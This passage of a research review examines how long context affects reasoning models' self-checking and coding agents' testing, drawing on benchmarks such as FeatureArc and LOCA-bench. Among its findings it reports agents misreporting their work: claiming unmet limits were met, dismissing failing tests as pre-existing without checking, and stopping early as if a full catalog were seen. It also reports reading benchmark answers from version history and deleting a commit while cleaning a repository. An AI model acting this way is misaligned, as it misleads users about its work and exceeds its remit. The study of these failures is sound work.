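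Using the same method, the researchers found that inserting text raised the model's stated confidence. They interrupted Qwen3-32B's drafts and had it rate how likely its partial solution was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For drafts written after long input, it chose the top rating 41.2% of the time with nothing inserted and 85.4% with 16,000 tokens inserted. For drafts written without extra text, the figures were 62.0% and 90.4%. Each comparison used the same drafts, so the higher ratings did not reflect better work.

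These percentages make the change look larger than it was. The model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, "Highly likely" and "Almost certain". When the researchers asked for a number instead, it usually gave 98 or 99. Higher stated confidence and less rechecking occurred together, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Attempts to restore the checking

To test whether the model only needed a reminder to check its work, the researchers took the olympiad traces written after long input, added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning, and let the model continue. They did this both with Shakespeare still in the prompt and with it removed.

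| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Long input, no added sentence | 67.0%, 6,252 tokens | 67.8%, 16,415 tokens |
| "Wait" added, irrelevant text kept | 68.3%, 8,058 tokens | 68.5%, 18,191 tokens |
| "Wait" added, irrelevant text removed | 71.8%, 10,301 tokens | 69.3%, 19,865 tokens |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7%, 9,240 tokens | 74.5%, 28,771 tokens |

The extra check was about half as long and corrected less when the plays were still in the prompt. For Gemma, it added roughly 1,800 tokens with the plays and 4,000 without them. Gemma recovered 1.3 of its 5.7 lost points with the plays present and 4.8 with them removed. Qwen recovered little either way, and its smallest gain, 0.7 points, is about three problems out of 400. The effect was in the same direction for both models, but only Gemma's result is large enough to rely on, and it comes from one benchmark.

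Similarly, a coding agent told to "check that again" late in a session might do only a short check. The count of checks would then rise while their quality stayed low. Gemma's result suggests that removing the old text before the check could help more than asking for the check.

The researchers also tried a prompt written for another model, DeepSeek v4, that sets the reasoning effort to "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to test every edge case. With this prompt, gpt-oss used 27,525 reasoning tokens when given a problem alone and 13,494 when the problem followed long input. Both figures are about 14% higher than with the ordinary prompt, so the long input still reduced reasoning by 51%. The reduction for Gemma also stayed the same, at 32%.

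This time, accuracy didn't track reasoning length. After long input, the maximum-effort prompt raised Qwen's accuracy from 67.8% to 70.5% and Gemma's from 67.0% to 70.9%, closing about half of each model's gap, but lowered gpt-oss's from 64.0% to 61.8%. The researchers conclude that prompting isn't enough to counteract the effect. That is true of reasoning length, but the result for accuracy depends on the model, and the differences could be due to chance.

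The last fix the researchers tried was further training. To choose where in training to intervene, they compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose intermediate training stages are public. After long input, the version that answers without a separate reasoning phase wrote more on MATH-500 (1,162 tokens, up from 925), while the version that had been through the first stage of reasoning training wrote less (1,908, down from 2,671). The finished reasoning model also wrote less. The tendency to stop early therefore seems to arise when a model learns to reason at length, perhaps because the training examples rarely have irrelevant text before them.

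The researchers trained the first-stage version further on a tenth of its original data. They left some examples unchanged and added Shakespeare text, one unrelated exchange, or several unrelated exchanges before the others, keeping the total to at most 16,000 tokens. They then tested the model with up to 32,000 tokens.

| Condition | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 94.5%, 2,671 tokens | 96.1%, 2,869 tokens |
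| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4%, 1,908 tokens | 93.8%, 2,806 tokens |
| 32,000 tokens of conversation | 89.1%, 1,611 tokens | 89.8%, 2,606 tokens |

Reasoning length recovered almost completely, but accuracy after 32,000 tokens of conversation barely changed and remained 6.3 points below the same model's score on the problem alone. The traces were less useful than traces of similar length produced without the conversation. An AI lab that measured only reasoning length would think it had fixed the problem.

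The training worked with a small amount of new data, which would not have been enough if models were unable to write long traces after long prompts. The shortening is therefore at least partly a learned response to an unfamiliar kind of input. The remaining loss in accuracy may have a different cause, such as the effect of length alone that Du and colleagues measured.

### When the problems are programs

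Rodionov and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on 1,055 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from coding competitions. The model reads a problem and writes a program, without a repository or any way to run code. The inputs had to be shorter, at most 32,000 tokens for Qwen3.5-27B and 28,000 for gpt-oss-120b.

| Model | Problem alone | Long input | Multi-turn |
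|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87%, 22,837 tokens | 85%, 17,429 tokens | 81%, 6,222 tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89%, 10,666 tokens | 88%, 7,173 tokens | 83%, 6,156 tokens |

After long input, gpt-oss did a third less reasoning and lost one percentage point. Much of what it left out apparently made no difference to its programs. Earlier conversation did more damage. Qwen's reasoning shrank by 73% and its accuracy by six points. (The two-problem condition gave one strange result: gpt-oss solved 51% of the problems in first place and 86% of those in second place. The paper doesn't explain it, and nothing similar happened with the olympiad problems.)

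Less checking can thus be harmless, or even welcome to someone who pays per token. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes "rechecking", in which a model verifies a result it already has, from "rethinking", in which it changes its approach. It argues that reasoning models recheck too often and should do so where experience shows that it helps. Rodionov and colleagues accept that irrelevant context may reduce such overthinking on easy problems, but they are concerned that models also reason less on hard ones, where accuracy falls. With long input, Qwen's reasoning on the olympiad problems shrank by two-fifths and its accuracy fell by 6.7 points, so at least some of the lost checks were probably finding errors. Requests late in a coding session are often hard too.

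### From reasoning traces to agents

After an edit, a coding agent faces a similar choice between running a test and writing its closing message. A model that is more likely to end its reasoning after a long prompt could also be more likely to end its turn. This prediction is reasonable, but *Reasoning Shift* doesn't test it and leaves realistic settings, including agents, to future work. The paper also doesn't explain what happens inside the model, so there is no known mechanism to look for in an agent.

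The effect might not carry over to coding agents. A model that rechecks a calculation by reasoning alone can repeat its mistake, but a failing test adds new text from outside the model, an error message at the end of the prompt, which may well lead to more work. AI labs also train coding agents on long runs full of tool output, so a long history may be much less unfamiliar to them than Shakespeare was to the models in this experiment. If unfamiliarity is a large part of the cause, agents could be less affected.

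The opposite is also possible, because an agent's history is largely the model's own earlier output, which is harder to ignore. In a small experiment in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 64 unrelated multiplications to solve in order, with its earlier solutions accumulating in the context. The model scored 46.9% overall, but fewer than 5% of its answers were correct by the end of the list. When they cut the reasoning every 2,048 tokens and kept only the question and the last 256 tokens, the overall score rose to 74.0%.

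The later multiplications were no harder than the earlier ones, so the accumulated text must have caused the sharp drop in the score. This supports the idea that irrelevant text can hurt a model's performance as much when the model wrote it as when someone else did. But the score doesn't measure checking. It also counts a multiplication as wrong if the model never reaches it, so some of the drop may be due to the model not finishing the list. The model is also tiny by current standards.

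*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) is closer to the original design and tests agents that use tools. It has 15 office-style tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from emails and course pages. The instructions stay the same while the material in the environment grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks in the smallest environment and 14.7% in the largest. GPT-5.2's completion rate fell from 72.0% to 21.3%.

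For most models, the number of tool calls rose with the amount of material up to 96,000 tokens and then leveled off, even though there was more to read. Zeng and colleagues describe the agents as becoming "impatient". In one task, the agent had to find every product in a store that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match, and stopped as if it had seen the entire catalog. A coding agent would make a similar mistake if it ran a few of the relevant tests and reported on all of them.

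Unlike the plays, the added material was part of the task. An agent has to read more pages in a larger store, so the work grew with the context. The largest environments also exceeded some models' context windows, and the harness then dropped the oldest text. A fall in accuracy therefore can't be attributed to length alone, and the benchmark doesn't record whether agents checked their own results.

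One variation in *LOCA-bench* bears on another suspected cause, the model's belief that it is running out of context. In environments of 128,000 tokens, the harness reported the remaining context after every tool call. GPT-5.2's runs grew from 141,000 to 617,000 tokens with these reports, whereas they should have become shorter if the reports made it rush. Its success rate rose from 38.7% to 41.3%, a difference of only two tasks with 75 runs per setting. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 21.3% to 33.3%, while the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from 10.7% to 4.0%. Telling an agent how much context it has left doesn't reliably make it cut its work short.

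Studies of coding agents give less support to a strong effect. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared different degrees of context management at a limit of 32,000 tokens. More management made the runs longer but changed the agents' behavior little, and the number of patch revisions differed by fewer than two per task. Adding a planning step affected checking more visibly, with the stronger models verifying less after their edits. The comparison didn't cover sessions as long as an afternoon's work, so it can't rule out an effect at 100,000 tokens. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) found that coding agents often continue to verify long after their code is correct, which doesn't fit well with a general tendency to stop at the first answer.

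No direct replication of *Reasoning Shift* with coding agents seems to have been published, although its resampling method would suit them well. A researcher could cut recorded trajectories just before the agent's closing message and let the agent continue from there many times. The prompt would contain the session's earlier requests in half of the runs and only the current request in the other half, with identical code on disk. The researcher would then measure how often the agent's next action is a test and whether that test can catch a planted fault. Because real history contains decisions the agent needs, the short prompt would have to restate them. Otherwise, a drop in the quality of the agent's tests could simply mean that it no longer knew what to test for.

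## When and how agents test during a single repair task

Researchers have recorded thousands of runs in which a coding agent starts fresh and repairs one fault. These runs show when agents test and what their tests contain, but they can't isolate the effect of context because nobody varied the agent's prior history. Most of the runs come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and a copy of the project, and hidden tests check its final patch (the changes it made to the code).

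### Test files over the course of a run

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,000 published runs by six models on the same 500 issues, and 2,000 new runs with altered prompts. All the runs used mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is a command line. Its standard prompt has one line about testing, "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust", and otherwise leaves testing to the model.

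The researchers looked for commands that write a complete Python file with a test-like name, such as `test_discount.py`. They divided the step at which the agent wrote the file by the total number of steps, so that they could compare short and long runs. If an agent takes 50 steps and writes test files at steps 20, 28 and 39, its first position is 0.40, its last is 0.78, and the span between them is 0.38. They also counted executions, meaning commands that run at least one of these files, however many tests the file contains. These are the averages for runs with at least one test file:

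| | Solved issues | Unsolved issues |
|---|---|---|
| Position of first test file | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Position of last test file | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Executions per issue | 4.82 | 6.45 |
| Executions per test file | 1.44 | 1.69 |
| Executions that ended in an error | 19.8% | 21.3% |

Agents were still writing tests in the last quarter of a typical run. Chance partly explains this, because if four test files were written at random moments, the last would come 80% of the way through the run on average. The figures therefore show that test-writing continues late into a run, but not that it increases toward the end.

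The agents ran their tests more often on the issues they failed to solve, probably because those issues were harder. Chen and colleagues don't claim that testing affected the outcome. About four in five test runs on unsolved issues ended without an error, even though the final patch was wrong. Some of those runs came before the final edit, and many of the test files contained little that could fail.

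### What the test files contain

The test files that five models wrote contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, or about five prints for every assertion. (GPT-5.2 wrote too few test files to include.) Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 prints and 5 assertions per solved issue.

Printing a value can be a real check if the agent compares the output with the requirement. In the online shop, `print(discounted_total(10000))` would show 10000 when the right answer is 9000, and an attentive agent would see the mistake. But the comparison happens only in the model's reasoning, so an agent that reruns the file after another edit and skims the output can miss a wrong value, because the command still ends without an error.

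MiniMax M2 wrote fewer assertions on issues it failed to solve than on issues it solved (4.7 vs. 7.4), but more print statements (39.8 vs. 30.7). No other model showed as large a drop in assertions. This resembles the complaint about fewer assertions, but it compares different issues, not early and late points in a session.

The researchers sorted the assertions into four types. The shares below combine their counts for the five models, and the examples are adapted to the shop.

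| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | `discounted_total(10000) == 9000` | 57% |
| Property, such as membership | `"discount" in receipt` | 20% |
| Sanity, such as existence or type | `discounted_total(10000) is not None` | 18% |
| Range, approximate value or expected error | `0 < discounted_total(12000) < 12000` | 5% |

A sanity check would pass even if the function returned zero. An exact check is much stronger if the expected value comes from the requirement. The programmer Yossi Kreinin, whom Luu quotes, suspects that when tests have fixed inputs and outputs, people and machines are tempted to copy whatever the code produces and convince themselves that it makes sense. Even an exact check can miss a bug if the input is poorly chosen. For example, `discounted_total(12000) == 10800` can't catch a discount that wrongly starts just above €100.

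The 5% in the bottom row includes all checks that the program rejects bad input with a specific error. Agents might test such cases in other ways, so the low figure doesn't prove that they skip edge cases. Chen and colleagues classified only the last recorded version of each file, so we can't tell from the percentages whether assertions got weaker during a run.

### Prompts for more test files and for fewer

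Models that wrote test files for more issues did not consistently solve more issues. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most, 74.4%, and wrote test files for 83.6%. GPT-5.2 may have checked its work often, because these figures exclude runs of the project's existing tests and short checks typed into the command line.

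The researchers changed the prompt for four models to test what the test files contributed, since comparing models can't separate that effect from the models' many other differences. They told two of the models to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Issues where the agent started or stopped writing test files as told | Issues solved | 95% interval for the change in solve rate |
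|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points |

None of the changes in the number of solved issues is statistically significant. The clearest case is GPT-5.2, which began writing tests for 466 more issues and produced 20% more output tokens, but solved the same number of issues as before. The set of solved issues did change, with 27 newly solved and 27 no longer solved. Some of that change is probably random variation, since each model attempted each issue only once per prompt.

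The two models told not to write tests both solved fewer issues, and the intervals allow for a loss of about six points. Kimi K2 Thinking also used 49% fewer input tokens, so some users might accept solving fewer issues. The experiment gives no good reason to think testing is useless, particularly as the agents could still run the project's own tests.

### Work that continues after the code is correct

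A test file's position in a run doesn't reveal whether the code was already correct when the agent wrote it. Cim and colleagues measured this by saving the patch after every step and later running the hidden tests on each distinct version. The earliest version that passes is the first correct patch. If it appears at step F and the agent stops at step S, then

termination lag = S − F

share of the run after the first correct patch = (S − F) / S

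Suppose an agent correctly fixes a bug at step 10 by changing `>` to `>=`. It then reruns tests, reads the functions that call the changed code and reviews its changes until it stops at step 50. The lag between the correct edit and the end of the run is 40 steps, or 80% of the run. If the agent had changed `>=` back to `>` at step 35 and never noticed, the run would have reached a correct patch but ended with a wrong one.

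The main experiments used two open models in the OpenHands harness, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The first three numeric columns show medians for solved runs. Because each median is calculated separately, they may not be exactly consistent with one another.

| Model and benchmark | Last step | Termination lag | Share of run | Later steps spent on verification |
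|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 48 | 16 | 35% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 54 | 18 | 37% | 62% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 95 | 57 | 60% | 59% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 108 | 56 | 54% | 48% |

Two commercial models behaved similarly on SWE-bench Verified, where verification took a median of 54% of the later steps for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. In these figures, verification includes running existing tests, writing and running new ones, and building the project. Rereading files and changes counts as exploration, which took another 15% to 29% of the later steps. Some of that exploration also counts as self-verification under this report's definition.

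The extra work sometimes broke a correct patch. Depending on the model and benchmark, 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a broken one. In many more, including 31% of Laguna-XS.2's runs on Multilingual, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it.

It would be unfair to call all the later checking waste, because the agent can't know at step 10 that it has finished. The measure also makes later checks look useless, because the score can't improve once the hidden tests pass.

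The medians cover only solved runs, which is a bigger problem for judging whether agents check less rigorously over time. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the issues in Verified. If an agent tested too little and submitted a wrong patch without ever reaching a correct one, its run has no termination lag. Agents could therefore have stopped too early in some of the unsolved runs, even though the lags in the solved runs are long.

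In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) counted the commands an agent ran after its first passing self-test, an event the agent can see. Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In 80% to 87% of these runs in mini-SWE-agent, it then submitted the patch it had when that first test passed.

Whether the extra work helps depends on the harness and the model. In SWE-agent, a related harness with a review step before submission, the agent changed its patch more often after its own tests passed. The researchers calculated that ending runs once the agent's tests passed would have lowered the solve rate by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early would have helped.

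### More checks without reliably better results

Many models now have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much computation the model spends on a task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared effort levels for eight models, using the same tasks and harness at each level. They had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in which an agent planned a check, ran one or compared a result with what it expected.

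On a sample of 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks, all eight models checked their work more at their highest effort level than at their lowest. This was true both for tasks that a model solved at both levels and for tasks that it failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 6.6 to 12.3 checks on tasks it solved at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

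These groups leave out every task whose result changed with the effort level, which is where extra checking could have made a difference. Across all 44 SWE-bench Pro tasks in the study, solve rates rose for five models between the lowest and highest reasoning levels, stayed the same for one and fell for two. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 54.5% to 72.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 59.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 56.8% to 50.0%. That drop was three tasks with one attempt each, so it could easily be chance. Higher effort also changes much besides checking, so the gains may have other causes.

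(The solve rates come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the original, an agent could find the official fix in the project's version history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest level tested.)

An agent can check its work at length and still miss a requirement. In the Terminal-Bench task `dna-insert`, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort level reported that its output satisfied a numerical limit, but the output exceeded that limit in the task's own test. The low-effort run passed. When cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it should have kept.

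Luu's Zstd experiment compares the amount and strength of testing more directly, with 160 runs for each instruction. Agents told to use Verus, a tool for proving properties of code, wrote a test for the format with four parallel streams in 89 runs, as did agents with no testing instruction. But the Verus group's tests were bad much more often, either because the expected result was wrong or because the inputs were too simple to expose a mistake.

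Agents told to use test-driven development, which means writing tests before the code, wrote twice as many tests but got below-average results. Of 160 agents told to audit the finished code, 151 reported a problem and changed something, but on average they did about as well as agents without the instruction. Luu warns against reading much into the ranking of the instructions, but the weak tests are visible in the code regardless of the ranking. Passing self-tests are also unreliable when requests follow one another. In *FeatureArc* (2026), only 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests.

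### How training changes the checks

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 programming tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. The reward was 1 if the finished code passed hidden tests and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for the agent's own testing.

The researchers counted the distinct verification commands that the agent ran after its final edit. This measure is better than a plain count of test runs because it counts a repeated command only once and excludes tests of code that the agent later changed. The discount request in the shop example would score zero because the agent ran its only test before the final edit.

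The average rose from 2.03 early in training to 2.53 late in training. The agent also checked more on three outside benchmarks, though the size of the change varied:

| Benchmark | Distinct checks after the final edit | Length of run, in model turns |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37 → 50 |
| ProgramBench | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155 → 123 |
| Terminal-Bench | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59 → 70 |

On ProgramBench, where the agent builds whole programs, it averaged about one check after the final edit despite taking more than 120 turns. The average was just as low in the much shorter runs on SWE-bench Pro, so the ProgramBench result doesn't show that long runs reduce checking.

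Ye and colleagues also compared runs of the same model version on the same task. Runs in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). Because the task is the same, its difficulty can't explain this difference, though it could explain the one between solved and unsolved issues. The result is still a correlation, and an agent whose work is going well may have more opportunity to write checks. The amount of checking is probably related to the quality of the work, but a four-point gap is small.

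How an agent checks its work evidently depends on how the developer trained the model. If a user switches models or the provider updates one, checking may therefore change for reasons unrelated to session length.

### How much context these runs involve

Agents don't check less toward the end of these single-task runs. This is weak evidence about how context length affects checking, because an agent has to read code before it edits and edit before it can test the result. Late steps would contain many tests even if a longer context made the agent somewhat less inclined to check. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Cim and colleagues varied context length or measured whether late tests were weaker than early ones in the same run.

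The runs are also short. In Chen and colleagues' data, dividing average input tokens by average model calls gives about 12,000 to 17,000 tokens per call for the four models with published figures. Qwen3-Coder's median context at the last step was 42,900 tokens in OpenHands and 20,500 in mini-SWE-agent.

In the experiment by Rodionov and colleagues, 16,000 tokens of unrelated text made a model stop reasoning sooner. Coding agents continued to test with more text than that in their context, which casts some doubt on whether the result for reasoning traces applies directly to agents. But the agents' context consisted mostly of material about the current task, and without a shorter version of the same runs, we can't tell whether they would have tested even more with less text in context.

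An afternoon's session goes well beyond this range. At the rate in Anthropic's walkthrough, the shop's eighth request would begin at about 90,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the median Qwen3-Coder run.

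## Self-testing across successive requests in one session

An agent making a single repair starts from a clean copy of the project, but by the eighth request in a session it is building on its work from the previous seven. *FeatureArc*, an October 2026 benchmark from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, comes much closer to testing this kind of session. It gave each of ten agents a series of requests that extend one feature, all in the same session, and never told the agent whether its earlier stages worked.

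### How the benchmark works

The researchers took 73 features from the histories of 53 open-source projects. In one example, the first stage adds a function, `app.run()`, that starts a job and returns its identifier. The second adds `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the job to finish. The third lets the feature accept files. If `app.run()` returns a wrong identifier, the second stage will probably fail too, however carefully the agent writes it.

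Each feature has 2 to 10 stages, for a total of 263 stages. The requests are large, with a median of 426 changed lines of source code in the reference solution. Each request describes the new behavior, lists acceptance criteria and gives the exact function names, parameters and error messages to use.

Ten agents attempted every feature, for a total of 730 runs and 2,630 stages. Nine ran in Claude Code, and the tenth, GPT-6 Astra, ran in Codex. Each agent had four hours per stage and could run any checks.

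After each stage, the researchers ran two sets of hidden tests:

- New-behavior tests fail on the reference code from before the stage and pass on the reference code from after it.
- Regression tests pass on both, so they show whether the agent broke something that used to work.

A stage passes if both sets pass. The agent never sees the result, and the next stage starts from whatever code the agent left. After the last stage, a separate check tests the whole feature on the final code.

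Hidden tests can't show whether an agent noticed its own mistakes, so three language models read the trajectories and recorded the result of the agent's last test command, how many of the acceptance criteria its checks covered, and whether it noticed an earlier failure. They did this before seeing any hidden test results. The majority label stood, and the paper's first author settled the items on which all three models disagreed.

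The first author also labeled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels. The two sets of labels agreed in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the kind of behavior, including 56 of 60 on whether the agent noticed an earlier failure. This agreement is good, but it depends on one person's judgment. One of the three labeling models, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the ten agents under test.

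### From the first stage to the whole feature

The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but only 28.5% of the whole-feature checks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on both, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

A feature with several stages gives an agent several chances to fail, so this drop doesn't show that the agents became less careful. Suppose an agent had a 62.7% chance of passing each stage, independently of the others. By the multiplication formula that Mittal used, it would complete 39% of two-stage features, 25% of three-stage features and at most 15% of longer ones. The benchmark has 16 two-stage features, 23 three-stage features and 34 longer ones, so the agent would complete less than 24% overall. The real agents completed slightly more.

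Most failures came early. In 36.2% of the runs, the agent failed the first stage and never recovered, and in another 20.7% it first failed at the second stage. Only 14 of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage passed the whole-feature check at the end.

Of the 273 runs that passed the last stage, 69 failed the whole-feature check, so a user who carefully tests only the latest request would accept all 69.

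### Errors that the agent inherits from itself

Agents passed a stage's new-behavior tests 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% of the time when they had failed it.

Part of this gap of 47.6 points could come from hard features, which tend to produce one failure after another, so the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. The figures were then 72.6% and 29.0%, so the difficulty of the feature explains little of the gap. Even in this comparison, weaker agents are probably overrepresented among those that had just failed, but the gap also appears within each of the ten agents.

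According to the labels, 72.9% of the later stages that failed did so because of a defect from an earlier stage, either wholly (47.1%) or partly (25.9%). Agents damaged the project's existing behavior much less often, in only 3.3% of the runs that ended with a working feature.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent didn't notice the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Noticing errors seems harder than repairing them, though the errors agents noticed may also have been easier to fix.

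Most inherited errors persist even when the agent starts a new conversation. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), each request started in a fresh conversation, and the agent inherited only the code. Only 8% to 30% of newly failing tests passed after the next request when nobody reported the failures.

### How much a green self-test tells you

Agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing self-test. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a passing self-test barely helped predict whether the code would pass the hidden tests.

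Here are the same figures for 1,000 typical stages. "Correct" means the new-behavior tests pass, and "not green" includes stages with a red result, an unclear result or no test.

| | Green | Not green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 389 | 115 | 504 |
| Incorrect | 349 | 147 | 496 |
| Total | 738 | 262 | 1,000 |

The self-test is green in 77% of the correct stages (389 of 504) and in 70% of the incorrect ones (349 of 496). By Bayes' rule,

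odds of being correct after a green test = odds before × (0.77 / 0.70)

Before the test result, the odds that a stage is correct are 504 to 496, or about 1.02. A green result multiplies them by 1.1, to about 1.11, which is a probability of 52.7%. A test that was green in 95% of correct stages and 20% of incorrect ones would multiply the odds by 4.75 and raise the probability to 83%.

Some agents' test results were even less informative than average. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 68.6% of the stages it ended with its own tests passing and 68.1% of those it ended with them failing. Gemini 3.8 Flash ended 97.3% of its stages with its own tests passing, but it failed about half of those stages.

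False greens were far more common after a failed stage than after one that passed. Of the 713 stages that followed a failure and ended green, 75.5% were false greens, meaning they did not pass the new-behavior tests. After a stage that passed, the share was 28.7%. One possible explanation is that agents write much weaker tests once something has gone wrong.

The tests were nearly uninformative whether the previous stage had passed or failed. After a failed stage, a green test raised the probability that the code was correct from 22.6% to 24.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.11. After a passed stage, it raised the probability from 70.2% to 71.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. False greens were more common after a failure because there was more wrong code for the tests to miss.

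Agents ended a stage with passing tests about as often after a failure as they did overall. They did so in 713 of the approximately 980 stages that followed a failure, or roughly 73%. The total of 980 is estimated from the 50 stages in which an agent noticed an earlier error, which make up 5.1% of the stages after a failure.

A programmer could therefore see more and more false greens over a session even if the agent's testing never changed. The figures below are a projection, not measurements from the benchmark. They start from a pass rate of 62.7% at the first stage and apply the rates of 70.2% and 22.6% at each later stage. The projection assumes that green tests are equally common after passed and failed stages, and it ignores regression tests.

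| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages that pass | 63% | 52% | 48% | 45% |
| Green self-tests that are false | 35% | 46% | 51% | 53% |

In the projection, the agent's tests are no worse at the fourth request than at the first, but the share of its passing tests that are misleading rises from about a third to more than half. Someone watching this would reasonably mistake the increase for carelessness.

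### Why the tests pass on wrong code

Poor coverage is only part of the explanation. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion. These stages passed the new-behavior tests 54.9% of the time, against 42.1% when the checks covered only some criteria. Comparing agents on the same stage gives a similar gap of 12 points. Of the fully covered stages that failed, 62% came after a stage whose failure the agent had missed.

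The remaining 239 stages failed even though they inherited no failure from the previous stage, had checks for every criterion and ended with passing checks. In 54.4% of these, the agent used wrong logic or misread the request, and in 24.3% it missed a case or built only part of what was asked.

A misreading is hard to catch with a self-test because the same model writes both the code and the expected result. Suppose the agent reads "10% off orders of €100 or more" as "more than €100". It might then write this test:

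```python
def test_discount_boundary():
    assert discounted_total(10000) == 10000
    assert discounted_total(10001) < 10001
```

The first expected value in this test is wrong, since an order of exactly €100 should cost €90. The test passes because the code contains the same mistake. It still looks much better than the test with only a print statement, because it checks the exact boundary and would fail if the discount started anywhere else.

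In a sample of 60 of these stages, the agents always had access to what they needed to meet the first hidden-test expectation that their code failed. The first author, who examined the sample, found that the current or an earlier request stated this expectation explicitly in 34 cases. It followed from the requests in 12 cases and from the project's existing code in 14.

Self-tests are also bad at catching wrong names. Of the 1,304 stages that failed the new-behavior tests, 236 failed because the hidden tests wouldn't compile against the agent's code. The agent was responsible in all but 8 of these, usually because a function was missing or took the wrong type of parameter. An agent that gives a function the wrong name will normally use the same wrong name in its own test, so the test passes. Such a false green may matter less to the user than one caused by wrong logic.

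Of the missing names, 44.1% were in the request for the current stage and 30.5% were in a request for an earlier stage. Losing track of earlier requests could explain the 30.5%. But agents missed more names from the request they had just received, which suggests that distance in the conversation isn't the main reason.

### Red results that agents explain away

In 367 stages (about 14%), the agent's last self-test failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. Running the same test on the stage's starting code would have shown whether it already failed there, but the agent did this before making the claim in only 23 of the 321 stages (7.2%).

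Many of these explanations may have been right. Real projects often contain broken tests, and the agents worked without internet access, which can make other tests fail. About 166 of the stages that ended red (45.2%) passed the new-behavior tests. The agents dismissed the failure in all but 46 of the red stages, so at least 120 of the 321 dismissals came in stages where the new behavior worked. But the agents rarely checked their explanations, so their reports read the same whether or not the explanations were true.

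In a long session, checking whether a failing test also failed before the current request can mislead the agent, because the earlier code includes its own changes from previous requests. Suppose the agent breaks the free shipping rule while carrying out request 3. At request 8 it sees a shipping test fail, reruns the test on the code as it was before request 8, and finds that it fails there too. The agent can truthfully report that the failure is pre-existing, even though its own change caused it. To rule this out, it would have to run the test on the code from before the session began.

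Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found agents setting problems aside in longer conversations. In *SWE-JOURNEY*, a language model played the user in coding sessions that averaged 18 turns. The researchers read the reasoning of eleven open models and looked for turns in which the model noticed a problem and dismissed it without evidence, for example by calling it "pre-existing" or "flaky". Such turns made up 4% to 17% of all turns, depending on the model. Because the total includes turns in which nothing went wrong, these percentages can't be compared directly with the 87.5%.

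### Does session length itself matter?

*FeatureArc* found no downward trend in pass rates at later stages among runs in which every earlier stage had passed. The rates at the second stage, the third and all later ones were between 66.6% and 77.7%. If a growing context made agents careless, these rates should have fallen even though the earlier code was sound.

They also compared stages by other signs of a long session:

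| Comparison | Gap in the share of stages passing new-behavior tests |
|---|---|
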